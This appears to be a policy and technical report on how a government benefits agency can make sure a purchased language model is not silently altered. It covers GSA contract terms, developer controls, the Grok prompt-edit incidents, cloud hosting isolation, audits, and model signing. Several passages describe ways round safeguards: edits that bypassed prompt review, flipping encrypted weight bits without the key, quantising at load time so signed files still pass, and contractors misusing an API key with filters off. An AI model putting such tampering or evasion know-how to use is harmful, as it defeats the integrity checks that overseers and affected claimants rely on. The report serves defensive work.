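| Purchases covered | Contracts for "AI capabilities", undefined | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which the model is a material feature and government data goes directly in or comes out |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | US-developed and US-run models preferred | US systems preferred; changes made for foreign governments disclosed |
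| Other companies in the chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate companion clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
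| Political neutrality | Detailed "unbiased AI principles" | Much the same principles, still detailed | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

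GSA dropped the ban on foreign components before any other provision. Industry had criticised the March draft as too broad, and in June GSA replaced the ban with a preference, according to Mondaq's (2026) comparison of the later draft with the final clause. The change did little to weaken protection against tampering. A component's origin may affect who can compel a change to it, but anyone with access can alter an American model as easily as any other.

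Flow-down was more contentious. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) warned that the June terms would bind companies that might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle. GSA also exempted fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights, from the requirements on origin and foreign control. It did not exempt models released with only their weights, so PSC got part of what it wanted.

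Suppliers also objected that the clause overrides their commercial terms. Many had expected to sell to the government on roughly the terms they offer everyone else. GSA added language under which the clause supplements the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, but it kept the override. The override is one of the more valuable parts of the clause for the benefits agency because, if the developer is the contractor, its usual right to improve the service whenever it likes cannot cancel its duty to give notice.

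Civil-liberties groups and companies complained about the neutrality rules, and four of the civil-liberties groups made them a key concern in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change to the rules with "Hallelujah", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought too vague for a contractor to understand.

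People who wanted stronger protection also objected to the June draft. An essay in Lawfare criticised it for not defining "government usage context", a phrase that helped determine what vendors could do with information about how an agency uses AI. The final clause defines the phrase in terms close to a test that Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July. The definition could matter to a benefits agency if a supplier's usage records revealed which kinds of claim the agency sends for extra scrutiny.

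GSA's June draft made the remedies more favourable to suppliers. It capped decommissioning costs, protected trade secrets, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause in September partly reversed these concessions by letting the government suspend use at any time, whether or not performance had suffered.

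GSA's public response to all this was general. A spokesperson said the agency was reducing duplicated burdens, clarifying definitions and improving "commercial workability". One change that fits this description lets federal contractors count some reports they already make under FedRAMP and other cybersecurity rules. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so readers have to infer its answer to a particular objection from the wording. Koses suggested using AI tools to find the differences.

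### When the developer compresses the model

Suppose the benefits agency buys its summariser from an integrator, which sends each claim to a model that the developer runs on its own machines. To save money, the developer compresses the model by quantising it, keeps the old name and tells neither the integrator nor the agency. The change raises the number of summaries that omit a diagnosis from 10 to 14 in every 1,000.

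The agency would start with the 30-day rule, arguing that the developer has replaced one language model with another because the weights and the file's hash are different. The integrator would answer that this is the same model, made more efficient, and that developers make such adjustments all the time. Both readings are plausible, but "replacing an LLM" most naturally describes a move to a different model or version, and a court might want evidence that the compression made some practical difference before calling the change material.

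The seven-day rule depends on practical differences, but it requires both the change and the damage to be "material". Four extra omissions per 1,000 summaries is a 40% increase in that kind of error. At an agency with 100,000 claims a year, the summary the caseworker reads would omit the diagnosis for 400 more people. The integrator could reply that accuracy on this measure has fallen only from 99.0% to 98.6%. If the compression had done no harm, the seven-day rule would not apply, even though the change would still be tampering.

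It is also unclear whether the developer has caused a reportable incident. The March draft used the definition in federal information-security law, which mainly covers events that endanger information or systems without lawful authority, and a developer has authority over its own model. The five-day rule for deprecations does not cover this case, because the developer never announced that it was retiring anything.

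The clause probably covers compression that noticeably harms the summaries, but may well not cover compression that doesn't. The agency could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence to its order saying that any change to the weights or their numerical precision counts as a material change.

The developer's engineers know what happened, but the integrator finds out only if they tell it or if its own tests are good enough to detect it. The Legal 500 observes that a contractor building on a commercial model may depend on the model's provider for this kind of information. The developer processes claims, so the integrator should have passed the clause's terms down to it. But the developer might say that it isn't a subcontractor because it sells a standard service to thousands of customers. The March draft avoided that dispute by making the contractor answerable for every "service provider",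 whether or not it was a subcontractor.

The agency itself is unlikely to notice. If it reruns 300 old claims, it should expect about three omissions from the original model and about four from the compressed one, a difference that could easily be chance.

If the agency finds out about the compressed model anyway, perhaps from a former employee, it can suspend use of the model at once, though its caseworkers then have to read every file in full. It can also demand that the integrator correct the problem under the ordinary federal terms for commercial purchases. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the integrator owes the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The developer pays none of this unless the integrator has negotiated a right to recover it. The agency still has to review the claims its staff decided while the compressed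 model was running, if it can establish when that was.

### Whether a promise can secure integrity

The argument for relying on contracts is that a supplier will lose money and customers if it breaks a promise to give notice, so a sensible supplier will keep the promise and the agency will get an unaltered model without inspecting anything. The compression example shows where this can fail.

Whether contractual liability deters the developer depends first on detection. If the developer saves $300,000 a year by compressing the model and has a one in ten chance of being found out, the consequences will deter it only if they would cost more than $3 million. The capped decommissioning costs come to a sixth of that, and the integrator pays them. Because the developer gains from the change while the integrator carries the liability, the deterrent is weaker even when detection is likely.

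The supplier may also be unaware of a violation. A duty to report violations within 72 hours of "actual knowledge" requires nothing of an integrator that hasn't learned of any, and could even reward it for not asking. The duty to vet subcontractors encourages inquiry, though "best efforts" is a flexible standard. The US False Claims Act is stronger. It allows the government to recover triple damages for knowingly false claims for payment, and treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The government would still have to prove that the claim was false and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay.

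Some duties may be impossible to perform. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) argued that the June draft imposed obligations that AI systems, and their providers' standard terms, might be unable to satisfy. Signing such a term makes the supplier liable without giving the agency any control over the model. The law firm Jones Walker draws a similar point from auditing. Auditors ask how a company designed a control, whether it has put the control into practice and whether the control works, and a signed notice clause is evidence only of the design.

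What a customer can require also depends on its bargaining power. GSA buys on an enormous scale, but it still retreated on foreign components, neutrality and flow-down. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. Even after the final text appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market. A regional benefits agency with one modest order would find it much harder to persuade a leading developer to freeze a version for it.

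Defenders of contract terms can fairly reply that the terms can influence a supplier even when the customer could not detect a breach. Few companies calculate the odds of being caught each time they release a model. They respond to liability by setting up procedures, which then also apply to cases that no customer would have discovered. A developer that must notify government customers of material releases needs a list of those customers, a person who decides whether a release is material, and a record of the decision. Once these exist, an engineer who wants to compress the model has to ask someone first. A right to audit adds to the effect, because employees write records differently when they know an outsider may read them.

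There are early signs of this. The Legal 500 advises contractors to rewrite their supplier agreements so that information about changes reaches them, and to set up escalation procedures that separate routine updates from material changes. This advice doesn't show what contractors actually do, and the clause is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The mechanism is still plausible, particularly for a developer whose government business is worth far more than the saving from compressing one model. Losing future contracts is a bigger threat to such a company than the clause's capped costs.

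Contractual liability is least effective at deterring intruders, disloyal employees and governments. An intruder has not signed the contract, a disloyal employee has already decided to break the rules, and a government that compels a change to the model can usually excuse the supplier from its promise.

### Terms that a customer can check

Australian guidance focuses more on engineering. The government's AI model clauses, which buyers can copy into their contracts, and its technical standard for AI together cover version control, rollback and whether a system learns in use. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad update. If the model were compressed without notice, rollback would be the remedy the benefits agency most wanted, because money would not improve the summaries. On a hosted service, rollback is possible only if the developer has kept the old version running or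 can restore it. GSA's March draft had a similar provision, asking contractors to make reasonable efforts to run old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one.

The agency can demand one fixed version of a system only if the weights don't change between releases. If they change as the system processes claims, the contract has to specify who may update the weights, from what data and how often. Australia led multinational guidance on AI supply chains, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, but such guidance binds a supplier only when a customer writes it into a contract.

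A promise becomes much more useful when the agency has some means of checking it. Five terms would help:

- A named version. The contract should identify the exact release, its numerical precision and the agreed configuration.
- A hash of the weights and of each configuration file. Even on a hosted service, where the agency cannot check it, the hash commits the developer to one particular file, and an investigator can later compare that file with the one on the machines.
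- A change log that covers every change, including those the supplier considers trivial. This takes the judgement about what is material away from the company that benefits from it. The supplier could leave an entry out, but a false record is harder to explain than a missed notice.
- A right to audit the developer's and the host's release records, which the integrator has to secure in its own contracts with them. The March draft promised only existing commercial documentation on request. An outside auditor could do the work if the developer will not open its records to customers.
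- Test access to the live service, at any time and with the agency's own questions. GSA's clause reserves a right to run automated assessments. The March draft specified that these would examine the system as deployed to government users, and let the government keep its test questions secret, so that a supplier could not tune the model to pass.

An agency that cannot get all five should probably press hardest for the named version and test access. Both are easy for an honest supplier to provide, and together they let the agency check for departures from a fixed standard without waiting for the supplier to report them.

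## Controls inside the developer and the hosting company

A developer can keep a promise to serve a named version only if nobody on its staff can quietly replace that version. Developers and cloud hosts use a fairly standard set of controls to prevent this, mostly borrowed from software engineering. The customer of a hosted service cannot operate these controls and rarely sees them working, so it has to judge them from what the supplier publishes.

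### From an engineer's desk to the live service

To release a compressed copy of the model that summarises the benefits agency's claims, an engineer at the developer has to read the original weights, make a smaller file from them, get somebody to approve it and put it on the machines that serve customers.

Researchers' laptops should not hold the weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware, though the speaker expected them increasingly to keep weights only in data centres. If the weights are only in a data centre, someone who steals or infects a laptop still has to break into the data centre to get them.

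An engineer needs permission to read a model's weights. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access that a task requires, for as long as the task lasts. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) describes controls of this kind that it planned in October 2024. Staff would get temporary access after responding to a prompt on a hardware security device, giving a reason and getting an employee's approval. An outsider who had stolen an engineer's password would still lack the device needed for access.

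An insider with access to the weights could try to copy them out of the building. Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL-3 protections* in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit works even against somebody with every permission. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

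She then proposes the compressed file as a release. A second person has to approve it, and the release system logs who proposed it, who approved it and what changed. One disloyal employee can't release a tampered file alone, unless the second person approves it without looking. The release system can also require provenance, a record of the source files and the build machine that produced the release. An intruder who puts a substitute file on the release server would lack a valid record for it.

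Changes to the configuration, including the system prompt, should go through the same review. Companies may be tempted to let some engineers bypass it, because a system prompt is only a few lines of text and engineers sometimes need to edit it in a hurry.

Finally, the developer releases the new version in stages, perhaps sending it 1% of requests at first, and rolls back to the old version if something goes wrong. This works well for catching crashes but poorly for catching subtle damage. In the earlier example, compression raised the number of summaries that omit a diagnosis from 10 to 14 in every 1,000. If the agency sends 400 claims a day, four reach the new version during the 1% stage, so it would take about two months on average for one extra omission to occur. The developer sees far more traffic, but it would have to compare summaries with claim files to spot the problem.

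None of these controls stops a change that the developer's own managers approve. In that case, they help the agency only by leaving a record that an auditor might later read.

### The edits to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It did not explain how that person had obtained the access to do so.

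It was the second such incident in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. That edit included an instruction to disregard sources that linked Elon Musk or Donald Trump to misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, attributed the edit to an employee, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*.

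Grok answers in public and the May replies were bizarre, so users noticed both edits before xAI announced anything. A benefits agency can't rely on users to notice an edit, since only a caseworker and a claimant are likely to see each summary.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team for incidents that its automated systems miss. The extra checks address the actual failure, but xAI did not specify them. Publication gives outsiders something to read, although the file on GitHub is a copy. Somebody who edits the prompt only on the live service leaves the published version untouched.

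When Grok later expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same unauthorised edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. A customer could not verify this explanation without access to xAI's change log.

### RAND's security levels and what developers claim

The 2024 RAND report introduced a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Nevo and colleagues defined five levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

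- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: operations that such an agency treats as a top priority.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". In the policy behind them, the company claimed it could protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

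Anthropic also widened the policy's exclusions that same month. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. This is a serious gap for the benefits agency, because a skilled employee with legitimate access is better placed than almost any outsider to alter a model unnoticed.

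The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that "corporate espionage teams" must include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so Anthropic had promised to withstand attackers at companies it relies on for hosting. One reply is that a host's administrators count as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise excludes. Anthropic could then keep its promise, but the promise would not cover those administrators.

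Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as requiring protection against insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive, and that it names RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Neither company's recommendation is a claim to have reached the recommended level.

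In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects that its current measures leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It also doubts that it could move its work onto isolated networks within the next one or two years. These are the company's own assessments, and the first covers only theft.

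### Which controls also protect integrity

RAND built its scale to measure resistance to theft. The July 2026 follow-up, which adapts the scale to developers' know-how and counts 44 routes of attack, is also about protecting secrets. Some of the same controls make a model harder to alter, but often only if the developer restricts write access to files as tightly as read access.

| Control | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on hidden changes |
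|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege, temporary access | Fewer people can copy the weights | Useful if it also restricts writing |
| Separate storage | A stolen laptop does not contain the weights | Protects the master copy, but not the copies on live machines |
| Limits on outbound data | Copying takes days | None, because an altered prompt is a few words going in |
| Approval by two people | One person cannot take the weights alone | Strong against one disloyal employee, if it covers releases and configuration |
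| Reviewed and logged configuration changes | None | Strong for prompts, filters and routing, unless someone bypasses the review |
| Staged release and rollback | None | Limits the damage once somebody notices |

Developers have started to focus more on integrity. Anthropic's roadmap defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs that an insider, an attacker or an AI model has manipulated training. If this works, it would protect the agency more than another limit on outbound data would. However, it is still only a target, and Anthropic would run the monitoring itself.

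A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would treat malicious modification of a model's weights, like theft of them, as a "critical safety incident". That part of the definition covers only unauthorised, deliberate and malicious changes to weights, so it would not cover compression that managers approved or the edit to Grok's prompt.

Controls on weights also do little to prevent unauthorised use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access lasted several weeks. Anthropic's monitoring had not detected it before an outsider tipped off the company,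 which then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights or reached customer data.

### How a cloud host can keep the developer out

A customer worried about the developer can use a host that gives the developer no access to the running service. One example is Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs models from several developers.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the developer's software into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. There is one such account for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to it, so it cannot see the logs, the customer's prompts or the model's answers. It should also be unable to alter the running copy, and would have to deliver a new version to AWS to change the model.

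AWS also limits its own staff's access. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Mantle, the software that runs the models, gives AWS operators no way to log in to the machines. It lacks the usual remote-login tools and consoles, and accepts a software update only after verifying its signature. The machines also produce signed measurements of what they have loaded, a technique that secure enclaves use to exclude administrators. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that every Bedrock model runs on Mantle.

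If AWS's description is accurate, a lone administrator at the host would find it very hard to read a claim or swap the model. But the agency has to trust AWS as a company, because AWS owns the account and decides which code to approve. If AWS chose to compress the model to save chips, the approved software could load the compressed version without triggering any alert. AWS's published assurances also deal mostly with the confidentiality of customers' data, and much less with whether the weights are the ones the developer delivered.

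The host can also change the separation between the developer and customers' data. Until June 2026, prompts and answers for every model on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Then Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either on Bedrock, customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and answers, which were kept for 30 days and could be reviewed by people. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* page listed sharing with the developer as the only permitted setting for these models.

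Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objected that customers had been paying for neutrality. It accepted that AWS could fairly make customers responsible for the setting, but complained that AWS gave no warning. Anyone with the right credentials could switch on sharing for a whole account with one command, and AWS had not yet published the policy template for blocking it. The documentation also did not explain how customers would learn that a model they already used had changed its retention rules.

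By November AWS had reversed the arrangement. That month's version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the sharing setting "legacy" and states that AWS does not share customers' content with developers. The Fable models still require AWS to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS staff may review traffic flagged by automated classifiers, and treats this as an exception to the rule that operators have no access. An AWS employee could therefore read a claimant's medical letter from storage, even though nobody can log in to the machine that summarised it.

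The benefits agency can avoid this by choosing a model such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS retains nothing. It can also forbid retention across all its accounts. Bedrock then rejects requests to any model that requires retention, so an employee who sends a claim to one gets an error message and the claim is not stored.

The customer also needs to check which product it is buying. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a separate service, similar in purpose to Bedrock, in which Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles login and billing. New models usually arrive there on the day of general release, whereas Bedrock follows its own schedule. A customer that wants to keep the developer out needs Bedrock, and the slower schedule may give it more time to test.

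### What outside assessors examine

Certifications are the evidence a customer is most likely to receive. For a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm checks a company's controls against published criteria. A Type 2 report is more useful because the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, typically by sampling changes and checking that they were approved. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks, and ISO 42001 does much the same for its management of AI. None of these normally involves comparing the weights on the live machines with the version the agency accepted. A SOC 2 report can still be decent evidence of protection against a disloyal employee, provided its scope includes the system that releases models. The agency should check the scope, since a supplier can hold a valid report that covers only its other products.

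The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, addresses the agency's problem more directly. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that year and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration, test a major update as if it were a new model, and help customers evaluate changes, for instance by offering preview access. They should also publish hashes of the components they hand over, which would not include the weights of a hosted model. The code is voluntary. If a supplier says it follows the code, the agency knows which practices to ask about, but not whether anyone has inspected them or the running model.

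Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly examine developers' claims about risk rather than these internal controls. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage independent evaluators to review their safety evaluations and risk reports. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, has already done such a review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover Mythos Preview.

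In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside the company could see far more than a reviewer who reads a report. But Amodei proposed the idea as a way to manage the pace at which companies build more powerful models, so the evaluators will probably concentrate on models in development and are unlikely to prioritise an older version that summarises benefit claims.

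Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The auditor could well examine how a company approves changes to a live model, but that will depend on the scope each company agrees to, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amazon did not sign, so an auditor under the accord would have no right to inspect Bedrock.

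An agency with a contractual audit right could ask for a narrower check by the supplier's existing auditor. On several unannounced dates, the auditor would hash the model file on the live machines, record the configuration in use, and compare both with the agreed version and the change log. For a model on Bedrock, the auditor would need access to both AWS and the developer. The check would detect approved compression as readily as a disloyal employee's edit, but only if the altered version was running on one of the chosen dates.

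## Encrypting and signing a model delivered to the customer

An agency that has the model file on its own machines can hash it to check that it matches the agreed version, without needing an auditor. But the developer has usually encrypted the copy to prevent theft, and a customer can easily mistake encryption for proof that nobody has altered the model.

### From the developer's machine to the agency's

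Suppose the benefits agency licenses a summariser with 70 billion weights, each taking up two bytes, so that the weights fill 140 gigabytes (GB). A careful delivery would go as follows:

1. The developer hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes.
2. It encrypts the files, signs the encrypted package as well, and sends it on a disk or over a network.
3. The agency checks the signature on the package and rejects a damaged or forged one.
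4. The agency obtains the decryption key, either from the developer or from its own store.
5. The agency's machine decrypts the weights, compares their hashes with the signed list and loads them into memory.
6. When the developer sends an update, the agency goes through the same steps and then decides whether to install it.

If the developer encrypts the same model again under a new key, the hash of the package changes even though the model does not. The agency therefore needs the hashes of the unencrypted files to recognise the model it tested, and should record them when it accepts the model.

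CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. The second check can detect a file that somebody swapped after the first. If the machine can hash one gigabyte a second, checking a 140 GB model adds less than two and a half minutes to a restart.

### What encryption leaves exposed

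Encrypting the stored files keeps them secret but does not necessarily reveal changes. In counter mode, a common method of encryption, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. The usual two-byte formats for weights use one bit of each weight for its sign. An attacker who knew the file's layout could therefore change a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 without the key, and the file would still decrypt without an error.

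Authenticated encryption closes this gap by adding a short tag, computed from the key and the encrypted data. The software refuses to decrypt a file whose tag does not match. However, if the developer and the agency share the key, either can produce a valid tag, so the tag does not show which of them made the file. A signature shows that the file came from the developer, provided that only the developer has the signing key.

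Authenticated encryption and a valid signature don't prove that the model is the one the agency tested. Suppose the developer's release staff pack version 3.2 by mistake when the agency has accepted only version 3.1. The package would decrypt properly and the signature would be genuine, so the agency would find the mistake only by comparing the hashes with those it recorded at acceptance. A model corrupted before the developer signed it would pass all these checks.

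Ordinary encryption also stops protecting the weights once the machine loads them, so an administrator could change some of them in memory while the file on disk still matched its hash. A developer can guard against this by releasing the key only to a secure enclave.

### Checking a large file in pieces

With a single hash of the whole file, the machine has to read all 140 GB before it can detect an error in any part. The developer can instead split the file into about 133,500 pieces of one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes) and hash each piece.

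A hash tree combines these hashes into one, called the root. Software joins the hashes of neighbouring pieces in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until only the root remains. Each level halves the number of hashes, so 17 levels can handle at most 131,072 pieces. This model has more pieces than that and needs 18 levels. The developer signs the root. Changing a weight changes the hash of its piece and every hash above it, including the root.

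To check one piece of the weights, the agency hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each level, and compares the final hash with the signed root. It needs 18 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in all. An auditor who has only the root could check any piece this way without receiving the rest of the weights.

Checking a random sample of pieces would show whether the developer had compressed the whole model, because almost any piece would reveal it. But if somebody altered a single piece, checking 1,000 pieces at random would miss it more than 99% of the time. The agency should therefore check every piece as the machine loads it.

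The agency could also use a plain list of hashes instead of a tree. A list of 133,500 hashes takes up about 4.3 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the weights, and the developer can sign it directly. A tree is mainly useful when the checker, such as a security chip, can store very little, or when an auditor needs to verify one piece without the full list.

### The OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a public standard for signing models. It released version 1.0 of the software in April 2025. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) set out the signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

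OMS produces one signed list of files and their hashes. The list can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model. This is useful because an altered tokenizer could make the model misread the name of a drug even if the weights were unchanged. The signature is in a separate file, so a developer can sign a model in any format without repackaging it. The benefits agency could make a second list that adds its own system prompt and sampling settings, and sign it when it approves the whole system.

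CoSAI treats a signature as a way to show who made a claim. The developer may claim only that the files have certain hashes, or also that it trained the model on certain data or that the model reached a certain test score. A signed claim can still be false. CoSAI expects customers to trust a developer less after discovering that it made a false claim, but this depends on someone detecting the false claim.

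It also advises developers to sign the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and release. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating the datasets and models that go into an AI system, likewise calls for integrity checks at every step of production.

A thief who steals a long-lived signing key can sign altered models until somebody notices. Sigstore, a project for signing software, reduces this risk by issuing short-lived certificates tied to a signer's account. According to its *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore also records each signing in an append-only log. A developer that watches the log can spot a signature it did not make. The agency can compare its model's hash with the developer's published hashes, or with those of other customers, to check that it received the same model as everyone else.

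A developer that does not want to advertise a government release in a public log can use a private log or conventional keys kept in hardware, which the software also supports. Both are reasonable for a sensitive system, but a log that only the developer runs gives the agency less protection against the developer.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt OMS. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature, and NVIDIA signs each version separately. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025 and called them the first in the world to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001. At Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, OpenSSF helped build a prototype that signs models automatically when their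 authors upload them.

The tools were still fairly young. Sigstore labelled the October 2025 version of its signing library "alpha", an early stage of development. In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who led the signing project, said on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026) podcast that he was joining OpenAI to work on security and privacy. His move may encourage developers of closed models to adopt signing, but it does not show that OpenAI signs the models it supplies. The published examples of signing mostly concern models that customers can download. An agency buying an encrypted copy of a closed model should ask for the contract to require that the model be signed.

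Customers also have to check who signed the model and which version it is. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users of Granite 4.2 and earlier to verify that a particular IBM account signed the model. Without that step, an attacker could replace the model and sign it with their own account. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, gives an example of using a different signing tool to check a Granite model labelled "latest". Suppliers normally move that label to each new release, so the check shows that Red Hat signed the model, but not that it is the version the customer tested.

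Someone may also change the model after the check. The summariser's 140 GB of weights will not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. An integrator may therefore quantise the weights to one byte each, which reduces them to 70 GB, or have the software do so as it loads them. The signed file on the disk then passes every check, but a quantised model writes the summaries. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this mismatch a "verifiability gap".

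CoSAI recommends that whoever quantises a model sign the result as a new model and record which one it came from. The agency would then test the quantised version before accepting it. It should also include the numerical precision in the configuration it signs, so that nobody can compress the model when loading it without changing an approved file.

### Who holds the decryption key

Who holds the decryption key determines whether the developer can stop a model that runs on the agency's own machines. The table covers machines without an enclave.

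| Who holds the key | Can the agency start the model alone? | Can the agency's administrators copy the weights? | Can the developer stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which releases it for each start or for a fixed period | No | Yes, while the model is running | Yes, by refusing the next release |
| Agency | Yes | Yes, at any time | No, apart from legal action |
| Both, each with half | No | Yes, while the model is running | Yes, at the next start |
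| Agency, developer and an independent agent, any two of whom can unlock the model | No, but the agent can help | Yes, while the model is running | No, if the agent cooperates with the agency |

A developer has fair reasons to keep the key: it can prevent a customer from using the model after the contract ends and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. But if the developer renews the key every 30 days, it can shut the agency out by not renewing, and the developer's government could order it to do so. At 400 claims a day, caseworkers would then have to read 12,000 files without summaries in the first 30 days. Anthropic told a court that it had no "kill switch" for its classified deployments, and a customer that wants the same assurance needs to ask who renews the key.

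If the agency holds the decryption key, it can run the model for as long as it likes, though the contract may forbid this. The developer then has to trust the agency's administrators not to copy the weights. An administrator with the key could also alter the weights. The altered model would lack a valid signature from the developer, but somebody who controls the machine may be able to switch off the signature check. The agency should therefore have people who do not administer the machines approve models and hold the key that signs the approvals.

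To split a key in two, the developer generates a random string of the same length and combines it with the key bit by bit. The agency gets the random string and the developer keeps the result. Neither half alone reveals anything about the key. Splitting the key protects the developer against a thief who takes both the disk and the agency's half, but it doesn't prevent the developer from withholding its own half.

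The agency is better off if the key is split into three shares, any two of which can reconstruct it, and the developer, the agency and an independent agent hold one each. If the developer goes out of business or breaks its promise to renew, the agency and the agent can unlock the model together. The contract has to define when the agent may help, and the agency should rehearse the procedure. A long grace period after a missed renewal would also give the agency time to find another model.

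### Approving updates and going back

With a delivered copy, the agency can finish testing an update before it reaches claimants. It installs the new version on a separate machine and runs both versions on the same old claims. Because it pays no fee per request, it can afford a much larger test than it would run on a hosted service.

A test on 300 claims could not reliably detect the compression in the earlier example. On 10,000 claims, the agency should expect the original model to omit about 100 diagnoses and the compressed one about 140. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The agency would need a quick way to check that many summaries, perhaps by comparing them automatically with diagnosis codes already on file.

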